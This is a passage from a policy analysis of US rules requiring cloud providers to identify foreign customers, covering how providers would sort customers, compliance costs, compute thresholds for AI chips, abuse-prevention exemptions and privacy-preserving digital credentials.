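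The provider can estimate the rates for domestic customers and honest foreigners by asking a sample of each for proof. The rate for evaders matters most for security, but the provider cannot estimate it this way, because evaders who pass look like domestic customers in its records.

### Accounts that remain unresolved

Some customers ignore a step-up check, lack the right document or fail the selfie. The best product in the US government study of remote identity checks wrongly rejected about a tenth of genuine users. If a tenth of the 72,000 flagged domestic customers and half of the 200 flagged evaders do not pass, 7,300 accounts remain unresolved, and the provider needs a default decision for them.

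If the provider treats these accounts as foreign, 7,200 domestic customers must either go through a procedure that the law did not intend for them or lose their accounts. The 100 evaders face the same procedure, though some may pass it with a false document or a nominee.

If the provider treats customers who don't answer the step-up check as domestic, the 7,200 get their accounts, but the error harms whoever the evaders attack. The provider may also have to explain to a regulator why it ignored a foreign signal. Once evaders learn that they can pass by not answering, all 200 will do so, and the check will affect only people who cooperate.

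How harsh it is to treat a customer as foreign depends on what the law then requires. Under the cloud proposal, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, but not their citizenship. A woman in Ohio without a passport might be unable to prove that she is a US person, but she could still open an account with her driver's license if the provider was willing to process her as a foreign customer. Treating unresolved accounts as foreign is therefore a fairly mild default for her. It would be much harsher if the rule made providers refuse foreign customers or get a license to serve them.

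Under EU tax law, a seller of digital services may treat an EU customer as a private consumer until the customer supplies a VAT number, even if the seller has information to the contrary, according to EUR-Lex. A business that withholds its number may therefore be misclassified, but it can correct the error at any time by supplying the number. A similar default would work for cloud customers who can readily provide a passport, but less well for the many Americans who cannot.

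The November 2026 chip rule uses both defaults. Its license requirement for data centers depends on what a company knows, so it does not presume that a customer with an unknown parent company is Chinese, although the Bureau of Industry and Security still requires checks on customers. If the designer of certain advanced chips is not "approved" or "authorized", however, a chip factory must presume that they are restricted data center chips unless it can show otherwise, and the rule leaves it fewer ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster. A factory has few customers and large orders, so it can investigate each customer, which a cloud provider with a million accounts cannot do.

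The cloud proposal sets no default for customers when it is unclear whether they are foreign or domestic. It has measures for customers whose identity the provider cannot establish, and these could work for both groups. The provider could let unidentified customers use their accounts with restricted permissions or closer monitoring while it tries to verify them. It would have to tell the Commerce Department how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified and when it planned to shut them off.

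A restricted account reduces the harm from both errors, since a domestic customer can still start work and an evader gets less computing power. It works better against unwanted AI training than against hacking, which may need only the one small server that the account still allows.

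## Whether a foreign-only duty becomes a check on everyone

In the earlier example of a provider with one million accounts, the sorting rule left 539,720 customers unquestioned, including 3,800 of the 4,000 foreign customers who were hiding where they were from. A provider that feared a penalty for missing them could ask every customer for proof of where they were from. The law would still cover only foreign customers, but Americans would have to show documents to prove that it didn't cover them. Many of the organizations that commented on the 2024 cloud proposal predicted this.

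They meant different things by a check on everyone. A provider might record every customer's details, demand proof from some domestic customers, or demand it from all of them. The table shows how each outcome would affect the 600,000 domestic customers in the example.

| Outcome | What the provider does | Domestic customers who must prove something |
|---|---|---|
| Universal collection | Records details from every customer, but verifies only those who say they are foreign | None |
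| Verification of a large minority | Also asks for proof from anyone with a foreign signal | 72,000 |
| Universal verification | Asks every customer for proof | 600,000 |

### Two readings of the proposed rule

The department's explanation of the rule in the preamble supports a narrow reading, because it separates collecting everyone's data from verifying foreign customers. The proposed definition of a CIP likewise refers to collecting information about a provider's "customers" but verifying the identity of its "foreign customers".

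The text of the regulation is less clear, and courts usually give the text priority over the preamble. Four provisions of section 7.302(d), as the Bureau of Industry and Security drafted it, affect domestic customers:

- **(d)(1)(i)** requires procedures for determining whether a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If the provider determines that they are, the rule does not apply to the account. But the provider must use "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claims to be a US person.
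- **(d)(1)(ii)** requires the provider to specify what identifying information it will obtain from each potential customer to make that determination.
- **(d)(1)(iii)** contains the minimum list of data and applies it to any "potential foreign customer".
- **(d)(2)(iv)** exempts an account from the rest of the rule if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons, using the same methods as for foreign customers.

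The preamble applies the minimum list to everyone, but the text does not. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a provider must ask every customer for some information before it can tell which ones are foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reads "any potential foreign customer" to mean every potential customer. On a literal reading, though, a provider could ask self-declared Americans for less than the full list if that was enough to determine their status.

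The text also gives an American two ways to leave the system. Under (d)(1)(i) the provider "determines" that the customer is a US person, while under (d)(2)(iv) it "verifies" this. If only verification counts, every American needs a document or some other independent proof.

On a narrower reading, the two provisions cover different customers. Most Americans would leave under (d)(1)(i), once the provider had looked at their declaration and other signals and found no reason for doubt. The second exit would be for people already in the verification procedure because they looked foreign, such as the US citizen in Berlin. Once her passport showed that she was American, the provider could stop treating her as a foreign customer. This is probably the better reading, because under the other one the first exit would have almost no effect.

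Its weakness is that the due diligence in (d)(1)(i) concerns the "true identity" of people who claim to be American, not just their status. A provider might be satisfied that a customer is in Ohio without knowing who she is. The clause appears to require at least some effort to find out, which is hard to reconcile with the preamble's statement that providers need not verify US persons.

The department's questions to commenters suggest that it was unsure how well the narrow version would work. It asked whether the minimum data would let providers tell foreign customers from domestic ones, and whether to require email or payment verification for all prospective customers, which would have been a light form of universal verification. It also asked whether providers should securely delete data on accounts that only US persons own and use, so it evidently expected providers to hold information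 about Americans.

### The argument that everyone would need proof

In 2021, when the Commerce Department was still gathering ideas, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, submitted its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats*. It argued that a foreign customer could trivially avoid an identity check by claiming to be domestic, and that to prevent this, providers would have to make domestic customers prove their identity too. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* repeated the point in 2024 in nearly the same words.

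ITIF's conclusion is correct if the purpose of sorting customers is to catch those who lie, but not if the law requires only a reasonable effort, because a provider can make that effort and still miss liars. By 2024, commercial products also already automated much of the document inspection that ITIF assumed staff would have to do by hand, in many languages.

The evidence that commenters cited most came from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the president. In December 2022 the White House asked it to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. NSTAC asked government agencies, companies and other organizations whether they could tell a foreign actor from a domestic one, and none had an easy or consistent answer. Its *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023)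 concludes that no method can tell them apart quickly and accurately on a large scale, especially in routine online transactions. Investigators have a better chance of identifying an attacker after an attack, but the work is often slow and expensive.

The committee also warned that extra requirements for foreigners would give attackers more reason to look American. It recommended measures against abuse regardless of who is responsible, and did not conclude that providers would end up verifying everyone. Its finding supports one step in ITIF's argument, that providers cannot reliably tell foreign customers from domestic ones remotely, but leaves open how providers would respond.

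The finding is based on what experts told the committee rather than on measurements. NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of attempts to separate domestic from foreign abusers. Its members also came from an industry that would have to pay for identity checks. Some government officials told the committee that such checks would make threats easier to monitor, though one admitted to having no data on whether the requirement would be useful.

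The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that because (d)(2)(iv) exempts an account only after the provider verifies US status, a provider must verify every potential customer and every beneficial owner to be certain of complying. It also complained that the proposal has no safe harbor, a set of steps that would protect a provider that followed them from penalties. Without one, the coalition said, a provider would not know what information is enough to treat someone as American, even for a service with very little computing power, or whether it could rely on the customer's own answer.

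This second point is stronger than the first because it holds even if the narrow reading is right. The department said in the preamble that unintentional violations would more likely lead to civil than criminal penalties, so an honest mistake could still be expensive. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a provider to ask everyone for documents, even if the rule doesn't require it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made the more careful claim that the proposal "encourages or effectively requires" providers to demand documents from their users (CDT, 2024). It reasoned that few documents prove US-person status and that a driver's license does not.

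CDT described a US person as generally a citizen or green card holder, but the proposal also includes anyone located in the United States. A customer in Ohio without a passport could therefore qualify through her location, and a provider might reasonably accept a domestic address and a home internet connection as evidence. CDT's concern about records is harder to answer, because providers that must show auditors how they checked a customer will tend to keep copies of the documents, including those of Americans whom the rule then exempts. CDT asked the department to list the acceptable evidence and to require providers to destroy documents promptly after confirming a customer's status.

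The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) predicts that the rule will "inevitably require that every American provide this information as well". The advocacy group argues that a provider cannot establish who is foreign without recording every user's location and personal details. This argument concerns universal collection, which the preamble proposed. Collection alone still carries a risk, since the group expected thousands of providers to hold data that hackers would want.

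### Whether the law allows a check on Americans

The trade association CCIA, whose members include major cloud providers, argued that providers would have to verify every actual or potential customer because they could not otherwise find out who is foreign. In CCIA's view, the rule would then in effect regulate accounts between American companies and American customers, which would exceed the power Congress granted in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, since the Act requires a foreign interest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the same objection.

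No court has ruled on this, because the department never issued a final rule. The government could reply that a provider has to ask some questions to learn whether a foreign interest exists, and that companies already screen all their customers under US sanctions, which rest largely on the same statute. That reply is a good defense of asking for a declaration and checking an IP address, which take the customer almost no effort. The government would find it much harder to defend a rule that made every American produce a passport to fall outside a power over foreigners. So the objection also gives a court, or the department, a reason to prefer the narrow reading.

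### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is that collecting customers' information is different from verifying it. An American who types in an address gives up some privacy, but does not need a passport and cannot fail a selfie check. Comments that equate the two overstate what the proposal would do to most domestic customers.

The proposal also does not require certainty. Providers would need a "reasonable belief" that they know who their foreign customers are, and would have to do "reasonable due diligence" on people who claim to be American. In the million-account example, about 98 percent of the customers without a foreign signal (528,000 of 539,720) were domestic. A provider could therefore reasonably believe that any one of them was American, even though the same procedure missed 95 percent of the evaders.

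Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the identification program depends on malicious actors telling the truth about their identity, nationality and location. He was predicting that the duty would stay narrow and hackers would get past it, rather than that it would become a check on everyone.

The department responded to complaints about collection by saying that many providers already hold the data. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition disagreed, saying that many companies do not collect such an extensive list at sign-up and that their systems gather, at most, what they need for payments and invoices. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because billing records usually include a name, an address and a means of payment, which make up a large part of the list. But a company that offers a free service may have none of these.

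Commenters in 2021 generally wanted universal verification, although ITIF did not. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued for a definition of IaaS so broad that it included online advertising services and payment processors. A rule that identifies Americans too would help anyone who wants to trace the operators of illegal websites. A duty to verify everyone would also remove the need to sort customers, but it would probably require a new act of Congress.

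The prediction that providers will verify everyone also assumes that they will fear penalties more than losing customers. One company told NSTAC that a foreign government's identification rules had seriously hurt its business there because customers did not want to supply the extra information. The European sellers that collected too little location evidence and the cryptocurrency companies that did not use their IP data had a legal reason to check more, but did not.

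The proposal's reporting rules could also encourage providers to readily accept claims of US status. Providers would report the foreign customers they had failed to verify, but not those they had mistaken for Americans, because they would not know about them. A provider that readily accepted such claims would therefore have fewer unverified customers to report.

### What it would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It assumed that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and keep the records. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the other main assumptions were a cost of $39 per check and between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year at each business.

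These assumptions explain a large part of the upper estimate:

1,837 businesses × 1,000 accounts × $39 ≈ $71.6 million

The rest is for tasks such as writing and updating the programs, certifying them and instructing foreign resellers. At the lower end, 25 businesses with 100 accounts each would check only 2,500 customers a year in total. This is implausibly few for an industry in which anyone with a payment card can open an account. It also shows that the department estimated the cost of checking a limited group of customers, not everyone who signs up.

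The next table applies the department's figures to the provider with one million accounts.

| Customers the provider checks | Accounts | Staff hours | Cost at $39 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest foreign customers with a foreign signal | 388,080 | 129,360 | $15.1 million |
| Customers who claim to be domestic but have a foreign signal | 72,200 | 24,067 | $2.8 million |
| Customers with no foreign signal | 539,720 | 179,907 | $21.0 million |

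Checking the last group would take about 180,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 90 full-time employees, and would more than double the provider's bill. The $21 million for this one company is about an eighth of the department's highest estimate for the whole industry.

A large provider would automate these checks, though. At the $1.50 per check assumed earlier, the last group would cost about $810,000. The best product in the government study of remote identity checks wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of participants. At that rate, it would turn away about 55,000 of the 528,000 domestic customers in the group. Having an employee spend 20 minutes on each of them would add around $2.2 million. The total of about $3 million is more realistic than $21 million, but it does not account for customers who give up. It also covers only an identity check, which an American can pass without proving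 that she is American.

Most of the million accounts would already exist when a rule took effect, so much of this would be a one-time cost. The department's estimate is annual and covers only new accounts, although under the preamble, providers would also have to collect data from existing customers.

Industry groups produced much higher figures. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, estimated $2.5 billion a year, nearly 15 times the department's upper figure. It started from the $25 billion that US banks spent on customer identification in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue, and applied the same percentage to the US IaaS industry's $48.6 billion in revenue. This method is weak because nothing suggests that cloud providers would spend the same share of their revenue as banks, which have to check everyone and follow much more detailed rules.

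The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. Reviews that last for months probably concern large corporate clients and are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who wants to rent a small server. They may be a better guide to the work of tracing a company's beneficial owners, for which the department's average of 20 minutes seems too low.

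One member of the coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. The company would have to pay most of this even if it verified only foreign customers. After that, verifying another customer might cost a dollar or two. Some providers could therefore decide that using one sign-up process for everyone is simpler than designing a sorting rule, explaining it to auditors and defending it after an attack.

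That reasoning does not work for free services, where even a $1.50 check may cost more than the provider earns from the customer. CCIA warned that providers would stop offering many free security tools, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Small businesses and civil society groups rely on these tools.

### How age limits sort everyone

Online age limits raise the same problem. A platform that must keep out children has to sort all its users by age, though most of them are adults. Australia and the United Kingdom have handled this differently.

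Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. A platform may not make government identification the only way to prove age. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told platforms they did not have to verify every user and could infer age from data they already held. For example, someone who opened an account in 2009 is almost certainly over 16.

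In January 2026 the regulator announced that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. Meta reported removing nearly 550,000 of them from Instagram, Facebook and Threads. These numbers show that platforms can sort users at very large scale without asking all of them for documents. They do not measure the accuracy of the sorting, because they leave out the children the platforms missed and do not separate out any adults removed by mistake.

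The United Kingdom set a stricter standard for pornography. Since July 25, 2025, sites that allow it have had to use "highly effective" age checks, and the regulator, Ofcom, does not accept users simply stating their age. Adults have to pass a check too, such as by showing identification, using a credit card or letting software estimate their age from a selfie. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell these checks, said soon afterward that the companies were carrying out an additional five million checks a day. Many people also looked for a way around them, and Ofcom found that daily use of VPN apps more than doubled, to over 1.4 million people in August, before falling to around 900,000 in November.

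The British and Australian laws are both meant to protect children, but only the British one routinely puts adults through verification before they can use the service, largely because the two regulators accept different evidence. The cloud proposal's "reasonable due diligence" is closer to Australia's "reasonable steps" than to the British standard, so a regulator could allow providers to infer that a customer is domestic.

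Inference would work less well for new cloud customers than for long-standing social media users, because a hacker can obtain an American card, address and internet connection before signing up, whereas a teenager cannot easily acquire an account that is fifteen years old. A provider knows much more about a customer who has paid from the same company account and logged in from the same office for years, so it could reasonably leave such customers alone and concentrate on new ones.

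Even a system that requests documents only in doubtful cases can expose those documents. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord said an attack on a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

### Checks that AI companies introduced themselves

Some AI companies have adopted identity or ownership checks that no general US rule required. In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organizations that wanted access to its most advanced models through its developer interface. A representative had to show government identification from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI applied the requirement to American and foreign developers alike, so it did not have to decide first who was foreign. It limited the burden by exempting developers who used only its other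 models.

Anthropic took a different approach in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its services, such as China. The restriction applies wherever the customer operates, so it resembles the ownership tests in export law. To enforce it, Anthropic needs to know who owns its corporate customers but does not need a passport from every user.

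These companies sold access to AI models rather than renting out servers, and they had commercial reasons to keep competitors away from their technology. Their choices are still informative because they could have verified every customer but did not. OpenAI checked everyone who wanted an especially valuable product, and Anthropic focused on who owned companies.

### The most likely outcome

Any rule like the 2024 proposal would almost certainly lead providers to collect information from every customer. A provider needs some information about a customer before it can classify them as domestic, and the preamble says that providers should collect it from everyone. For most Americans, this would mean a longer sign-up form and a provider that keeps more of their data.

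The evidence that the duty would lead providers to verify everyone is weaker. The proposal's text does not clearly require it, the statute may not permit it, and companies in comparable situations have often checked less than they were supposed to. The proposal does not require providers to catch every determined impostor, though ITIF is right that they could not do so without questioning people who look domestic. Some providers would probably verify everyone anyway, especially those that sell expensive services and can spread the cost of one system over all their customers.

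Providers across the industry would most likely end up verifying a large minority of their customers. In the example, the provider would ask 46 percent of all its customers for proof, but only 12 percent of the domestic ones. The 12 percent figure was invented and may be too high. European sellers reported that two items of location evidence conflicted in 1 to 10 percent of sales. At those rates, the provider would ask between 6,000 and 60,000 of its 600,000 domestic customers for proof. The true share would depend on how many signals a provider used and how many of its customers lived or worked abroad.

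Enforcement could change this result even if the text stayed the same. If the department accepted a documented sorting procedure as due diligence, providers could leave most Americans unverified. If it penalized a provider whenever a foreign attacker passed as American, the only safe policy would be to ask everyone for proof, and even that would not stop a nominee with a genuine passport.

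## Limiting who is asked for proof

Regulators can reduce the number of Americans who have to show documents by narrowing the verification requirement. They can apply it only above a set amount of computing power, as the November 2026 chip rule does, or excuse providers that are good at preventing abuse, as the 2024 cloud proposal would. They could also accept a digital credential that shows a customer's status without revealing their name, though no US rule for cloud providers appears to do this yet.

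### The unit behind the chip rule's threshold

The November rule's license requirement for data centers applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The unit dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits on AI chips. For a single chip, the formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

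MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chip makers count each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives a similar result for both. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

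Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This figure already includes the doubling, so:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips

A data center can therefore supply up to 758 H100s without exceeding the threshold. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the 95th full server would exceed it. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but the bureau does not count that speed.

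| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |

At the B200's rating, the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta would come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

The bureau also uses TPP to set limits for individual chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing some license applications for chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, chips must be below 21,000 TPP and meet a limit on memory speed. The bureau gave Nvidia's H200 as an example.

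TPP measures speed, so it does not limit how much computing a customer does over time. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which the revoked Executive Order 14110 initially required developers to report AI models. But they could train a capable model much sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 758 H100s could match that in about five months.

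### One customer or all of them together

It is less clear whose computing counts toward the 12 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule refers to data centers that supply significant volumes to "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, but its explanation refers to "an entity". The law firms' summaries are also split, since Morrison Foerster's uses the plural and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular.

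The threshold probably applies to all of a data center's covered customers together, because the rule calls it an "aggregate" and ties it to what the data center provides. The bureau has used clearer language when it wanted to limit each recipient. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the licensing scheme that the November rule rescinded, had an exception for small shipments. The exception allowed up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to "any single ultimate consignee", according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*.

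This evidence is not conclusive, because "aggregate" could also mean the total number of chips that one customer uses. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how to add up the chips as key issues for public comments, which the bureau is accepting until January 19, 2027. Until the bureau clarifies the point, a cautious operator will add together the chips used by all its covered customers.

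The difference matters most for small customers. Suppose 32 companies with Chinese parents each rent three servers, or 24 H100s, from a data center in Japan. Each uses about 380,000 TPP, or 3 percent of the threshold, but together they use 12.15 million. Nobody needs a license if the threshold applies to each customer, but if it applies to the total, the operator has to know who owns even the companies that rent only three servers.

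An operator can avoid asking some customers for proof by counting chips. If its site has fewer than 759 H100s and no links to other sites, it cannot exceed the threshold whoever its customers are. A larger operator can keep a running total of the chips it rents to customers it has not yet classified. If it has 5,000 H100s and has established that customers renting 4,600 of them have no parent in D:5 or Macau, the other 400 chips amount to at most 6.3 million TPP. It could wait to ask the remaining customers for proof until their total nears 758 chips, then start with the largest. But the rule's summary also calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, and the bureau might not accept this calculation as a substitute.

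### Linked sites and recommender systems

Operators have to count linked data centers together, so splitting a cluster between two buildings does not lower the total. If two linked sites in Japan each supply 400 H100s to covered customers, each site has 6.3 million TPP, but the operator must count 12.7 million. An operator that moves work between sites worldwide may therefore need one customer list for all its sites outside the United States.

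The threshold does not appear to count unrelated operators together. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of three operators, for a total of 2,100, and its rentals alone would not put any of them over the threshold. Operators normally cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere. Training one model across several unconnected clusters is slower and harder, which limits the benefit to the customer, but the customer could also run separate projects on each cluster.

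The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on what the customer does with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it exempted these systems because they do not pose the same national security threat. A Chinese online retailer that chooses which products to show its shoppers may therefore use more than 12 million TPP without a license. But the retailer could use the same chips to train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole machines does not normally see which programs run on them. The pattern of chip use may give some indication of the purpose, although recommender systems need training too. In most cases the operator will probably have to ask what the chips are for and write the answer into the contract.

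Only advanced chips count toward the threshold, so customers who rent ordinary servers don't have to provide proof. The threshold therefore suits a rule about AI training, but not the 2024 proposal's original purpose of stopping hackers.

### An exemption for preventing abuse

Section 7.306 of the 2024 proposal would exempt a provider from running a CIP, and so from verifying its foreign customers' identities, if the Secretary of Commerce found that its "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" (ADP) followed security best practices. The provider would send the secretary a written description of the program. It could also apply for an exemption covering only a particular type of account, such as free trials, or one of its foreign resellers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

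Commenters in 2021 disagreed about the exemption. Many hoped the department would publish best practices that providers could follow instead of paying for identity checks. Some opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the executive order.

An abuse program looks at what an account does, so it doesn't need to know whether the customer is American. Suppose a customer opens an account on Monday, and on Tuesday the customer's server starts trying thousands of passwords on other companies' computers. The provider can see the unusual traffic, or the targets may complain. The provider can then suspend the server and look for other accounts with the same payment card or software.

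An attacker suspended by one provider may just move to another, so the proposal also encourages providers to work together in a consortium. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a study of how such a consortium could work. The institute was conducting the study with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit through which security companies share information about attacks. If members shared what they learned, a provider could recognize an attacker that another member had just removed. The institute suggested that providers in allied countries might join voluntarily, which would leave attackers with fewer places to go.

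The institute expected identity checks to have limited value. It thought they might lead attackers to use more American "strawman" subscribers, or fake American identities with a US IP address, and would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers. It therefore wanted the department to make abuse prevention the normal route and the CIP the alternative. It also asked for three changes to the exemption:

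- **More time.** Providers would have one year to set up a CIP. The institute wanted that period to stop running while a provider made a good-faith attempt to build an abuse program.
- **A standard.** The department would state the minimum elements of an acceptable program, so that providers could judge their chances before spending money on one.
- **Protection against sudden withdrawal.** A provider that lost its exemption would immediately be in violation, because it would have no CIP. The institute wanted it to have a chance to fix the problems first.

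These requests reflect a real weakness in the exemption. An identity check costs a dollar or two per customer, while an abuse program needs skilled staff and an approval that the department could refuse or revoke. A small provider might choose the CIP because it is the safer investment. A consortium could help by spreading the cost.

The case for monitoring conduct is strongest for foreign customers who pass as American. In the earlier example, the sorting rule flagged only 200 of the 4,000 evaders, while a monitoring program that eventually detected one in ten would find 400. It would also find American attackers, whom a foreign-only duty doesn't cover.

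However, the provider would find attackers only after they did something suspicious, and some attacks take only minutes. Some attackers also use a rented server in ways that look normal, such as storing stolen files. Security companies scan other people's computers for legitimate reasons, so the provider would still have to question some honest customers. Investigators could also lack the customer records that the department wanted to exist before an attack, because an exempt provider might have only an email address and a card payment.

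### Why conduct does not reveal who is training a model

Monitoring is much less useful for enforcing a rule about who may train AI models. Breaking into a computer is wrong whoever does it, but training a language model is an ordinary use of a cloud service. If a company with a parent in Shenzhen and a company in Boston trained similar models, they would place similar loads on the same chips. A provider might recognize from the heavy, steady use of many chips that a customer was training a large model, but it would still have to find out who the customer was.

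The 2024 proposal partly reflects this difference. Its exemption applies to the duty to verify identities, which comes from the 2021 executive order. The duty to report foreign customers' large training runs came from the 2023 order, so an exempt provider would apparently still have had to work out which customers were foreign. An abuse program could have helped it notice the training runs, and it would then have had to check only whether the few customers responsible for them were foreign.

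Even that would not be enough for the November 2026 rule, because its headquarters test depends on the customer's parent company. An excellent record of stopping attacks does not show who owns the customers, so an exemption based on that record would not fit the rule's purpose.

### How a credential can disclose one fact

An American who shows a driver's license to prove one thing also reveals her name, birth date and address. A digital credential can separate these facts. The international standard for mobile driver's licenses, ISO/IEC 18013-5, already allows this for the information on a license. If an issuer added a field that stated whether the holder was a US citizen or permanent resident, a cloud provider could check it as follows:

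1. The issuer confirms the holder's identity and status, and the holder's phone creates a secret key that cannot leave the phone.
2. For each fact, the issuer combines the value with a random number and computes a short code called a hash. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the fact without the random number.
3. The issuer digitally signs the list of hashes, together with a public key that matches the secret key on the phone, and sends everything to the phone.
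4. At sign-up, the provider asks only for the status field. The phone shows the holder this request, and she approves it with her face, fingerprint or passcode.
5. The phone sends the status, its random number and the signed list. It also uses the secret key to sign a new challenge from the provider, so that nobody can reuse an old response.
6. The provider recomputes the hash of the status, finds it in the list and checks both signatures.

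The provider learns that the issuer gave this status to the person whose credential is on the phone. It receives the hashes of her name and address but cannot read them.

The signed list can still identify her indirectly. If she uses the same list with two providers, they can compare records and see that they share a customer. An issuer can reduce this problem by giving each phone a batch of single-use credentials.

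A zero-knowledge proof solves it more completely. It mathematically convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The signed list stays on the phone, which proves a statement such as "I hold an unexpired credential from an approved issuer, its status field is US citizen, and I control its secret key." The provider can check the proof but sees neither the signature nor the hashes. Each proof looks different, so two providers cannot match them. Google added such proofs to its digital wallet in 2025, initially to let people show they were old enough to use a service, and published the underlying software that July.

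### Which credentials people have

By late 2025, about 20 US states and Puerto Rico issued mobile driver's licenses. No federal agency appears to publish a count of holders, but several million people probably had one, out of more than 230 million licensed drivers. These licenses have no general field for US-person status. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' guidelines include fields that show whether a license is enhanced, whether it meets the REAL ID standard and whether the holder has only temporary lawful status. The enhanced-license field could prove citizenship in the few states that issue those licenses, but the other two fields have the same weakness as an unmarked REAL ID card.

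Passports are a better starting point because they state nationality. In November 2025, Apple began letting Americans create a digital ID from a US passport, at first mainly for airport checkpoints. Google had already introduced a similar feature. Independent apps such as ZKPassport and Self read a passport's chip and produce a zero-knowledge proof of the holder's nationality. All of these require a passport, which only about half of Americans have.

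The European Union is further along in law, with a 2024 regulation that requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Using the wallet is voluntary, and it must let people share only the facts they choose. Companies that want data from a wallet must register and declare what they intend to request, which should discourage a provider from asking for a name it does not need. The wallet's basic identity data includes nationality.

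Few Europeans are likely to have a finished wallet yet, though many use older national apps. Poland's mObywatel had more than 8 million users in 2025. Since 2010, holders of Germany's identity card have been able to confirm their age or place of residence online without giving their name. For an American rule, however, a European wallet has the same limits as a foreign passport.

Like physical documents, these credentials do not show where their holder currently is. Companies also need a different kind of credential. The European Commission proposed a digital wallet for businesses in November 2025, but a US provider would still need reliable information about an American company's owners to put into such a credential.

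### What a one-fact credential changes

A credential reduces the data a provider holds, but not the number of people it has to ask for proof. In the earlier example, 600,000 domestic customers and 4,000 evaders say they are American, so a provider that demands a credential from all of them must ask 604,000 people. If a tenth of the domestic customers have a suitable credential, the other 540,000 would have to prove their status another way, probably by photographing a document.

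The provider could instead ask for proof only from the 72,200 people who claim to be domestic but have a foreign signal. The US citizen in Berlin could then prove her citizenship in a few seconds without sending anyone a picture of her passport. An intruder who copied the provider's records would learn that she is American, but not her birth date or passport number. The provider would still not question the 3,800 evaders who have no foreign signal.

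A credential is harder to fake than a photographed license because the issuer has signed it. A scan from a breach such as IDScan's would not help an evader, because it does not contain the secret key on the victim's phone. The evader would need to deceive the issuer, gain control of someone's unlocked phone or persuade an American to help.

Removing the name makes such helpers harder to detect. If one woman in Houston opens 50 accounts for other people, a provider that has her name might notice, but 50 anonymous proofs would look like 50 different Americans. The credential can include a pseudonym, a code that stays the same each time a holder uses one provider but differs at every other provider. The provider would then see that one person had opened all 50 accounts, but two providers still could not use the codes to match their customers.

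The 2024 proposal would need to change before providers could rely on such a credential, because its due diligence clause concerns a customer's "true identity" and a proof without a name shows only that the customer is American. The department would have to decide whether it also wants to know who these customers are. If it doesn't, investigators would get no name from the credential after an attack, although the provider might still have payment records.

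The table compares the three designs, using the same one million accounts where numbers are possible.

| Design | Customers asked | Data held | Evaders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Those who rent advanced chips, including small customers if their combined use could exceed the threshold | Ownership records and the number of chips each customer rents | Some front companies with large orders; no hackers on ordinary servers |
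| Exemption for preventing abuse | None because of nationality, but some because of suspicious activity | Activity records for every account | Those whose attacks the provider notices; not those who only train models |
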